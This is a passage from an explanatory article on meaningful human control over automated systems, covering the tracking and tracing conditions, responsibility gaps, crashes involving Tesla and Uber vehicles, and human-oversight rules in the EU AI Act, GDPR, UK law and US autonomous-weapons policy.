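Tracking concerns how a system's behaviour varies with people's reasons. Those people need not be operators, and may be designers or lawmakers who are nowhere near the system when it acts. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic engineering, which focuses on the causal link between a controller and a machine. A system can therefore satisfy the tracking condition with nobody at the controls, and a full control panel does not guarantee that it will.

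In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car failed to respond to human reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, point out that the car obeyed its controls and would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But the driver, who had left the driving to the car, also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not reliably respond to that intention. Its sensors missed the lorry crossing the road. When its repeated warnings to take the wheel had no effect, it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane.

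Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control. A car that detected an inattentive driver and stopped safely would be more automated, and would also follow the driver's wishes better. Train passengers already accept a similar arrangement, in which they cannot steer or brake but the train takes them where they meant to go.

A system's surroundings can also help it satisfy the tracking condition. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy it by running in a separate lane, because the road's designers have removed the situations it handles badly. This partly answers Robbins's worry that the theory requires machines to respond to moral reasons as people do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole arrangement of people, machines, roads and rules, so no single device needs a general understanding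 of morality.

They therefore reject Asaro's view that a person must always decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They disagreed with him less in practice, because in 2018 they judged that existing robotic weapons would fail to track human reasons if left to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. These weapons could not follow the legal reasoning about necessity and proportionality, or distinguish ordinary civilians from civilians who seem to have joined armed resistance.

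Operators still matter because an unattended system can respond only to the reasons that people built into it or its surroundings, and conditions may change after deployment. An operator who notices something that nobody foresaw can act on a new reason. A control panel helps with tracking when it lets the operator do this.

### Whose reasons count

The definition requires that the reasons be human but does not specify whose reasons count. This is a practical problem for a car when its driver wants to speed, the law forbids it, and a cyclist wants more room.

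Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a scale that orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. They start from Michon's 1985 model of driving, which separates planning a trip, manoeuvring in traffic and operating the controls. They think this model makes it too easy to count as in control, since a person could do so merely by choosing a destination. It also leaves out everyone except the driver.

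Philosophers of action supply the rest of the scale. One action can have many nested explanations. A driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to get home early to sleep well and do a good job the next day. The intention to steer is a "proximal" reason, simple and close to the action, while the plan to get home is more "distal". Laws and social norms, which belong to governments and societies and constrain what individuals plan, are more distal still. The scale depends only on the order of the reasons, so a delay of about 14 minutes between a person on Earth and a vehicle on Mars does not change it.

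To show how an engineer might use the scale, they propose two rules for an imaginary car. The car ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, and it responds to the most proximal of the reasons that remain.

In the first story, Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives home by hand in thick fog. The car lets her steer until she is about to hit a wreck she cannot see, then swerves around it, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to go straight on. In the second, John is using the autopilot when he reaches the accident. The car starts to pull over so that he can help, but he grabs the wheel and accelerates to get away. The car then disables the controls, stops, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest, because the legal duty to help outranks his plan to go home.

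Many people would welcome Lucy's car and resent John's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend such a car, and say that other rules could leave drivers more freedom. Rules that favour more distal reasons can go wrong because distance on the scale does not measure importance. Suppose a driver planning to reach work early decides to slow down for children near a school. The plan is more distal than the decision to slow down, so these rules favour keeping up speed unless an even more distal law or norm protects the children. The scale is useful for listing the reasons that bear on a decision and the people who hold them, but somebody still has to judge how important each reason is.

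Engineers have begun to turn these judgements into numbers. For *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, Suryana (2026) interviewed experts about the reasons that matter in everyday traffic and encoded such reasons in software. This added layer evaluates a car's possible paths alongside its existing planning and control software. In one test case, overtaking a cyclist, the method scores each path by the reasons of the people involved and the balance between them. This usefully opens the trade-off to inspection, but it does not show that the designers chose the right balance.

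### How much responsiveness is enough

No system responds correctly every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, depending on what is at stake. A care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a shop robot. A self-driving car must follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten customs of the road, but it does not need to follow the laws of war.

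An error rate alone is not enough to set the threshold. If a program misidentified one object in a thousand, someone using it to sort holiday photographs would hardly notice. A weapon with the same error rate that examined 10,000 objects a day would make about ten mistakes, and the consequences would depend on whether the misidentified objects were rocks or ambulances.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent, which suits engineers who want to improve a design. A regulator who must approve or refuse a product still needs a cut-off point, which the theory does not supply. Measurement can help inform the choice. In driving-simulator experiments, Suryana found that behavioural data could capture some aspects of tracking in particular encounters, but not tracing. One proposition attached to Suryana's thesis is that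 nobody will ever hear a system described as "fully under meaningful human control".

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises a difficulty that better measurement would not remove. The paper takes tracking to require that a system identify the relevant human reasons, weigh them and act on the result, much as in the alignment problem of making AI systems act on human values. But the reasons may not favour a single best action. Suppose an employer must choose between an experienced applicant and a more original one, and neither seems better overall. The two are not exactly equal, since one more month of experience for the first applicant would probably not make the choice any clearer. Recommendation software that ranks one above the other settles a question that the employer's reasons left open. It might do better to report that both choices are reasonable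 and leave the decision to a person.

### What counts as a reason

The philosopher Veluwenkamp finds the word "reasons" ambiguous. It can mean a motivating reason, which is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire, or a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use "reasons" for intentions, plans, norms and values, which Veluwenkamp says are not strictly reasons.

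Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. Drug addicts act on motivating reasons all the time, since they want the drug and believe that taking it will satisfy them. But they cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. If responding to desires were enough, the addict would have full control, and the theory would lose the distinction it was meant to draw between acting with control and acting without it.

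Kozlovski sees an advantage in using "reasons" broadly, because different designs need to respond to different things. A car should follow its passenger's choice of destination, but not a wish to cause a traffic jam by crawling along in the left lane. Designers still have to decide what a system should do when people are mistaken. The scale of reasons can deal with many factual mistakes. If a driver heads for a bridge without knowing that it has collapsed, the driver's intention is to go on, but the plan is to arrive alive, so a car that follows the plan will stop. The scale helps less when all of someone's aims are bad, from the nearest intention to the most distant plan.

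Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking may not identify who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that knowing whose reasons a system tracks helps to show who controls it, but on some moral theories, normative reasons belong to nobody in particular. A classical utilitarian thinks that everyone should bring about the most happiness, so if the danger to a child is a reason for the operator to stop the car, it is equally a reason for the designer. The car's stopping therefore does not single out either of them.

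Defenders of the theory could reject such moral views, or return to motivating reasons and give up the support of guidance control. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves and tracing to settle who is responsible. This seems the best solution even for people who are not utilitarians, because a car that stops for children does what almost every bystander would want, yet the bystanders do not control it.

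### A system that follows bad reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They conclude that the weapon satisfies tracking because it does what the commander wants and responds to the battlefield features the commander cares about. They also conclude that the commander is clearly culpable. In their view, meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good but does not guarantee it.

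Veluwenkamp's reading should lead to the opposite verdict. The presence of civilians is a reason not to attack whether or not the commander cares about them, and the weapon does not respond to that reason. If tracking means responding to normative reasons, the attack fails the condition.

Both readings have problems. If a system need only follow its user's aims, a tyrant could have meaningful human control over a weapon used for massacres. If it must follow the facts that count for and against an action, a machine that always did the right thing would qualify even if it ignored everyone's wishes, and it would be odd to call that human control. The original definition allows both readings because it refers to "relevant" human moral reasons, and people must first decide which reasons are relevant.

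The choice between senses of tracking affects what a legal requirement would achieve. If the law required only the sense that the commander's weapon satisfies, it would not prevent the unlawful attack. It would only make it harder for the commander to blame the weapon.

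## Tracing: someone must understand the system and answer for it

The commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack is easy to blame, because one person understood the weapon, chose to use it and knew who would answer for the result. After most accidents with complex machines, nobody fits that description so neatly. Tracing, the second condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place on meaningful human control, requires that somebody does. At least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy a system must meet two requirements at the same time:

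- They understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have, or are in a position to understand this.
- They understand that other people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects, given their role, or are in a position to understand this.

The first requirement concerns what a system can do, not how it works inside, so a learned model can still meet it even if its designers cannot explain any of its outputs. Someone who could easily have found out what the system can do also counts as "in a position to understand" it, so people cannot escape responsibility by never asking.

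Tracing builds on Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement, under which people make a way of deciding their own by "taking responsibility" for it. They do this when they see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to those effects. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin afterwards. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a system, however intelligent, is in a similar position if no person understands and endorses what it does.

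### Responsibility that begins earlier

A drunk driver may be too impaired at the moment of a crash to notice or react to the danger. The driver is still responsible, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. If somebody had caused the same impairment by secretly drugging the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases with several people and a machine that makes decisions. When a modern airliner comes dangerously close to another aircraft, their collision-avoidance systems coordinate to steer them apart. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency. They can override it, and there are policies for when they should, for instance when the other pilot is obviously overriding theirs.

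Suppose a pilot has good reason to override the system but discovers, a second before a collision, that the cockpit does not allow it. The pilot can no longer prevent the collision, but might have been able to before the flight. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots must check beforehand whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, or have others check for them. A pilot who could have checked and did not may be responsible for the collision, much as the drunk driver is responsible for the crash.

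This duty has limits, because a pilot cannot repeat the work of every engineer, inspector and mechanic. If one of them failed, responsibility may lead to that person. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult. The two Boeing MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) reports that sensors linked to a new automatic control system were faulty and that the pilots did not know the system was installed. They therefore could not check it, so responsibility has to lead to people whose work came before the flight.

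For a military commander, the check could be very long. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can obey the laws of war in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general may be officially required to assess all this and still be unable to. Even a well-informed commander may not feel that the weapon's actions are their own, since people who rely on computers for decisions can come to feel less responsible for the results.

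Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that tracing is more than a way of finding someone to blame. A person who knows a weapon's limits and expects to answer for what it does has both the knowledge and the motive to stop a bad mission before it begins.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that no such person exists for some machines. Normally, a machine's manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and so transfers control and responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator. A candle needs no written manual because everybody knows how candles behave, so people who burn down their house with one are responsible. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

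No manual can reliably describe a machine that keeps learning while it works. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the decision depended on what the vehicle had recorded on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive for half an hour and makes them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors to learn.

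In 2007, the philosopher Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, which Nyholm summarises in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017). Sparrow considers each candidate for blame. He argues that the programmers cannot fully control or predict what the weapon will do, and that the commander's orders do not fully determine it. The weapon, in his view, acts for reasons of its own, but it cannot suffer punishment, so holding it responsible makes no sense.

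The shared argument has four premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it well enough.
2. When a machine learns and acts by itself, neither its makers nor its users have enough control or foresight.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. The harm is nevertheless one that somebody should be blamed for.

The last premise is easy to overlook, but it distinguishes a responsibility gap from a mere accident. In Matthias's example of an accident, a technician steers a Mars vehicle by remote control, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

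Matthias and Sparrow also draw different practical conclusions. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must therefore find a way to deal with the gap, both morally and legally. Sparrow's argument supports not using the weapons at all.

### Which premise fails

Few critics reject the premise that responsibility requires control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off, who is blameless, but only if they drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. What the driver did earlier therefore counts as part of their control. Nyholm adds that people can be responsible for harm they could not predict in detail. Someone who chooses to use a randomly behaving device that they know is dangerous cannot excuse the harm by saying they did not know what it would do next.

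Matthias partly anticipates this point in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it did not properly disclose their dangers, but calling this a separate question. It does not seem separate. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. They could not know which healthy patients would receive a frightening diagnosis, but they knew that some would. The people who chose this trade-off are to blame if it was unreasonable; otherwise, nobody did wrong.

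Nyholm mainly objects to the premise that nobody has enough control. People decide that a self-driving car will go to the supermarket or that a military robot will fight in a particular war. They also supervise these machines and stop or modify them when they perform badly. Nyholm compares this to a bank robbery in which an adult directs a child who carries the gun. The adult is responsible, even though the child does most of the work. Nyholm would look for the people responsible for a car by asking who supervises it, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands at least roughly how it works.

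Writing about killer robots in 2019, the philosopher Himmelreich also rejected the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argued that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

The comparison with the bank robbery works best when one person is clearly in charge. The owner of a private car may choose the destination while the manufacturer determines how the car drives, and Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility between them. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about gaps are still justified when many people play a part without obviously working together. Being able to update a car also gives only limited control, because an update made after a crash can prevent only later crashes. Nyholm accepts that a real gap could appear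 if people lost control of a robot and could not stop it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the idea of a responsibility gap, in which blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed, contradicts itself. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

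They also trace the belief in gaps to three mistakes. The first is to assume that every terrible outcome must be somebody's fault. The second is to look only at those nearest to the harm and miss indirect blame. A person who sabotages a car is to blame for the crash, even though someone else was driving. The third is to reason that because a human soldier would be guilty of a war crime, the same act by a robot must call for the same blame. Young children would be a better comparison, since they can do harm without being moral agents, and we see no gap when we don't blame them.

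These explanations are more persuasive than the charge of contradiction, which depends on a particular meaning of "fitting". Nyholm describes what Danaher calls a "retribution gap", in which people strongly want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. Such a gap involves no contradiction, and it could cause serious trouble in a court or a grieving family. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, later proposed splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

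### Control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp had already proposed replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a "control gap". An agent has a control gap if its actual control over its actions falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. For human beings, moral control means the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that lacks this ability should be built to imitate it.

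A control gap exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable. A drunk driver has one from the moment the car starts, even if nobody gets hurt, while a sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in their eyes does not. A self-driving car that cannot handle people crossing outside marked crossings may have a control gap for years before it hits anyone. The concept's main advantage over the responsibility gap is that it applies before anything goes wrong, whereas a responsibility gap becomes a question only afterwards.

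Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that somebody has a duty to close such gaps. For machines, this duty falls on what they call "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, as opposed to the operators who directly take part in what a system does. Enablers can make a machine respond better to moral reasons, give operators meaningful human control over it, add safety barriers, or restrict where people may use it. If they neglect this duty and the machine harms someone, they are indirectly to blame. The theory does not say how much risk is acceptable, so it shares tracking's problem of how to set a threshold.

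Even if these critics are right about blame, responsibility can fail in other ways. Calvert and colleagues report that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and only the first, the culpability gap, concerns blame. In the second, a public agency cannot explain its decision to a citizen. In the third, people more generally become less able to explain their behaviour to one another. In the fourth, the people who design or use a system are unaware of their obligations, or lack the ability or motivation to meet them. This last gap is close to what tracing is supposed to prevent, and it can exist before any harm occurs.

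### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. By absorbing blame, a human operator can protect the technology and the company that made it.

David Abbink, a Delft professor who studies human-robot interaction, explains in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) that this can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the user. The article describes a Tesla driver, Jeremy Banner, who died in Florida in 2019 after a lorry turned onto the road in front of his car. He had switched on the autopilot ten seconds before. Calvert and colleagues cite takeover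 times of 2 to 26 seconds, so a rule that the driver is always responsible can demand more than many drivers can manage. The public may not object to such a rule. Abbink reports simulation studies in which people held the driver responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable.

The best-known case in which an operator took the blame is less clear-cut. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

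| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determined that a collision was imminent. Its design ruled out emergency braking that could only soften the impact, and relied on the operator to take control. |
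| About 1 second | The operator looked up. |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour. |

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests without fully replacing them. It had also removed the second operator from each car and rarely reviewed operators' behaviour, though it had the means to. Other factors were Arizona's weak oversight of such tests and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions"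 by Uber.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The offence was a felony that a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if Vasquez completed probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which also asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

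The NTSB's findings suggest that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez therefore had more control than Elish's term implies, and watching television at the wheel was a serious failure. But the NTSB also called this kind of distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Uber had given one person a dull task that people predictably do badly, and had removed much of what could have kept a lapse from killing someone. Both Vasquez and Uber deserve blame, and prosecuting the operator alone is unfair because it can assign so little of that blame to the company.

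### When no single person knows enough

The Tempe crash probably does not violate the tracing condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it. The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the driving system as a factor. People at Uber knew that they were testing unfinished software, and were at least in a position to learn how supervisors behave when a car drives itself for hours. Several people could have understood the danger and their responsibility, yet the car was not under adequate control. The condition does not require the person who understands to be paying attention or to have the power to change anything.

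Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which tracing fails. The programmers of a weapon know exactly what it cannot do, but do not feel responsible for its use because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but overestimate the weapon because they are poorly trained. No individual both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Although nobody has bad intentions and all the necessary knowledge exists, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control and that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

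Insisting on one person may seem arbitrary when the organisation as a whole knows enough. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that many philosophers regard companies and states as moral agents, because their procedures can produce decisions that none of their members supports. Abbink also says that "at least one person" often means organisations and groups in practice. If an organisation can understand a weapon and answer for it, perhaps the programmers and commanders together satisfy the tracing condition.

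This may be a good way to decide who should pay compensation, but it does not help with prevention. The programmers' knowledge protects nobody unless it reaches someone who is deciding whether to use the weapon and who cares about the answer. When responsibility is shared too widely, victims can also find it hard to hold anyone responsible. *Find the Gap* argues that modern organisations rarely put people in roles where those harmed by a system can make them answer for it. Abbink's position is stricter than the mention of groups suggests, because it holds that everyone involved should be aware of their responsibility. If they are not, Abbink says, the organisation must admit that the system is no longer under meaningful control and must not tell users that it is.

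Someone may still be to blame when tracing fails. Somebody decided to send the weapon to commanders without adequate training, and on Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account that person may be indirectly to blame for what follows. The harm would have no culprit only if nobody could reasonably have discovered that the commanders misunderstood the weapon. In this case, the programmers could easily have discovered it by asking the commanders what they thought the weapon could do.

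## What laws and treaties require

The legal texts on human control use phrases such as "human oversight", "meaningful human involvement" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than "tracking" and "tracing". These phrases differ in what they require. For example, if a trained reviewer has the power to reject a system's outputs but approves them all, whether anyone has broken a rule depends on which text applies, and sometimes on why the reviewer approved everything.

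### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to select job applicants. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what the rules cover, including risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 14 also requires human oversight, particularly for risks that remain after the provider (usually the company that developed the system) has dealt with the others.

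According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as it stood in July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to do five things:

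- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The dermatologist who knew nothing about the gap in the training pictures could not do this.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Act stresses this for systems that recommend decisions to people.
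- Interpret the output correctly. A recruiter who sees a score of 70, for example, needs to know whether it means a 70 per cent chance of success or a better result than 70 per cent of applicants.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter could interview someone whom the software ranked last.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

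Article 14 obliges the provider to make human oversight possible, but it does not oblige the overseer to exercise it. A provider could therefore comply even if the reviewer approves every case. Article 26 separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A deployer seems to meet most of this duty by appointing a trained reviewer who is free to say no, even if that reviewer approves every case. A regulator who wanted to object would probably have to rely on the word "effectively" and show that the workload or the design of the screen made real checking impossible.

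The item on automation bias is especially weak, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides whether one person must review 200 applications in a morning. The requirement is also hard to enforce, because it is much harder for an inspector to check whether reviewers remember the warning than whether the manual contains it.

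Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requires an actual check, so two reviewers who approve every match without looking would not comply. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies have some of the strongest reasons to use such systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

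None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

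The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards and guidelines meant to help companies comply were not ready. The standards are important because Article 14 sets no numerical requirements, such as how many cases a person may review in an hour or how many errors an effective overseer should catch. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so the people who write the standards will largely decide how demanding Article 14 is in practice.

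### Human involvement in decisions about individuals

Data protection law already applies to many of the same systems. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Because of the word "solely", an organization might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve" at the end.

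European data protection authorities stated in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A person who routinely applies a computer's results without any real influence on them does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, even though the lenders make the final choice.

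Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Since the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

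The Act does not fully define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A minister can also declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations would give organisations certainty, but they would let the government approve a weak form of review without changing the Act.

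An organisation now gains less from a sham human review. Under the old rule, adding a reviewer could make a forbidden decision lawful, whereas now calling the review meaningful mainly saves the organisation from providing the safeguards. A careless human review may be worse for the person affected than none, because if it passes as meaningful, they lose the specific right to have a human look at the case again.

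LOTI, which promotes innovation in London's local government, produced *Humans in the lead* (2026) with the law firm Shoosmiths. The report rejects review that is only a "token gesture" and says councils should aim to have competent people examine each case properly while there is still time to change the outcome. A housing officer who reviews an eviction after the tenant has left is too late to help, however carefully they read the file. An officer who sees only the software's recommendation, without the tenant's documents, has nothing to compare it with. The review is also a formality if the officer sees everything but needs a manager's permission to disagree.

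The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, comes closest to addressing the reviewer who approves everything. Its earlier guidance on AI warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The approvals would not be illegal in themselves, but the organisation would have to provide the safeguards required for automated decisions. According to Stevens & Bolton, a law firm, the ICO published new draft guidance on 31 March 2026, partly because of the rapid spread of AI.

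The second half of the ICO's test is necessary because a record of constant agreement proves little by itself. Suppose that the software is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and that a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of these errors and never rejects a correct output. This reviewer rejects 0.8 per cent of cases, so the chance that they approve 100 in a row is 0.992^100, or about 45 per cent. A careful reviewer and one who never looks could therefore easily have the same record. Over 1,000 cases the chance falls to about 0.03 per cent, so a reviewer who approves them all is probably either missing errors or checking software that makes fewer than assumed.

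### Human judgment in American weapons policy

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Defense Department policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment".

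The 2023 version's provisions are more specific than its best-known phrase. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it.

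American policy requires human "judgment", which is a looser requirement than "control". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The policy does not require a human in the loop. The Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, contrary to some news reports, the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

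The directive has separate rules for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every target. Its text therefore does not support a department official's claim that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The claim appears in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a news report on the planned update.

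A reviewer who approves every target could therefore comply with the directive, because for some weapons it doesn't require anyone to approve individual targets. When an operator does make that decision, the directive requires "appropriate care" and respect for the laws of war, so approving targets without looking would violate it. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of targets per operator.

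The operator's approval can also change which rules apply to the weapon. A "semi-autonomous" weapon, which attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, does not need the senior officials' approval as long as it isn't meant to work autonomously in any mode. If operators approve every target without thinking, such a weapon may behave much like an autonomous one that never went through the review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack.

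The term "specific target groups" is also vague. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation. The commander chose the group, but if the drones hit something else, it is unclear whether the commander's judgment covers that attack.

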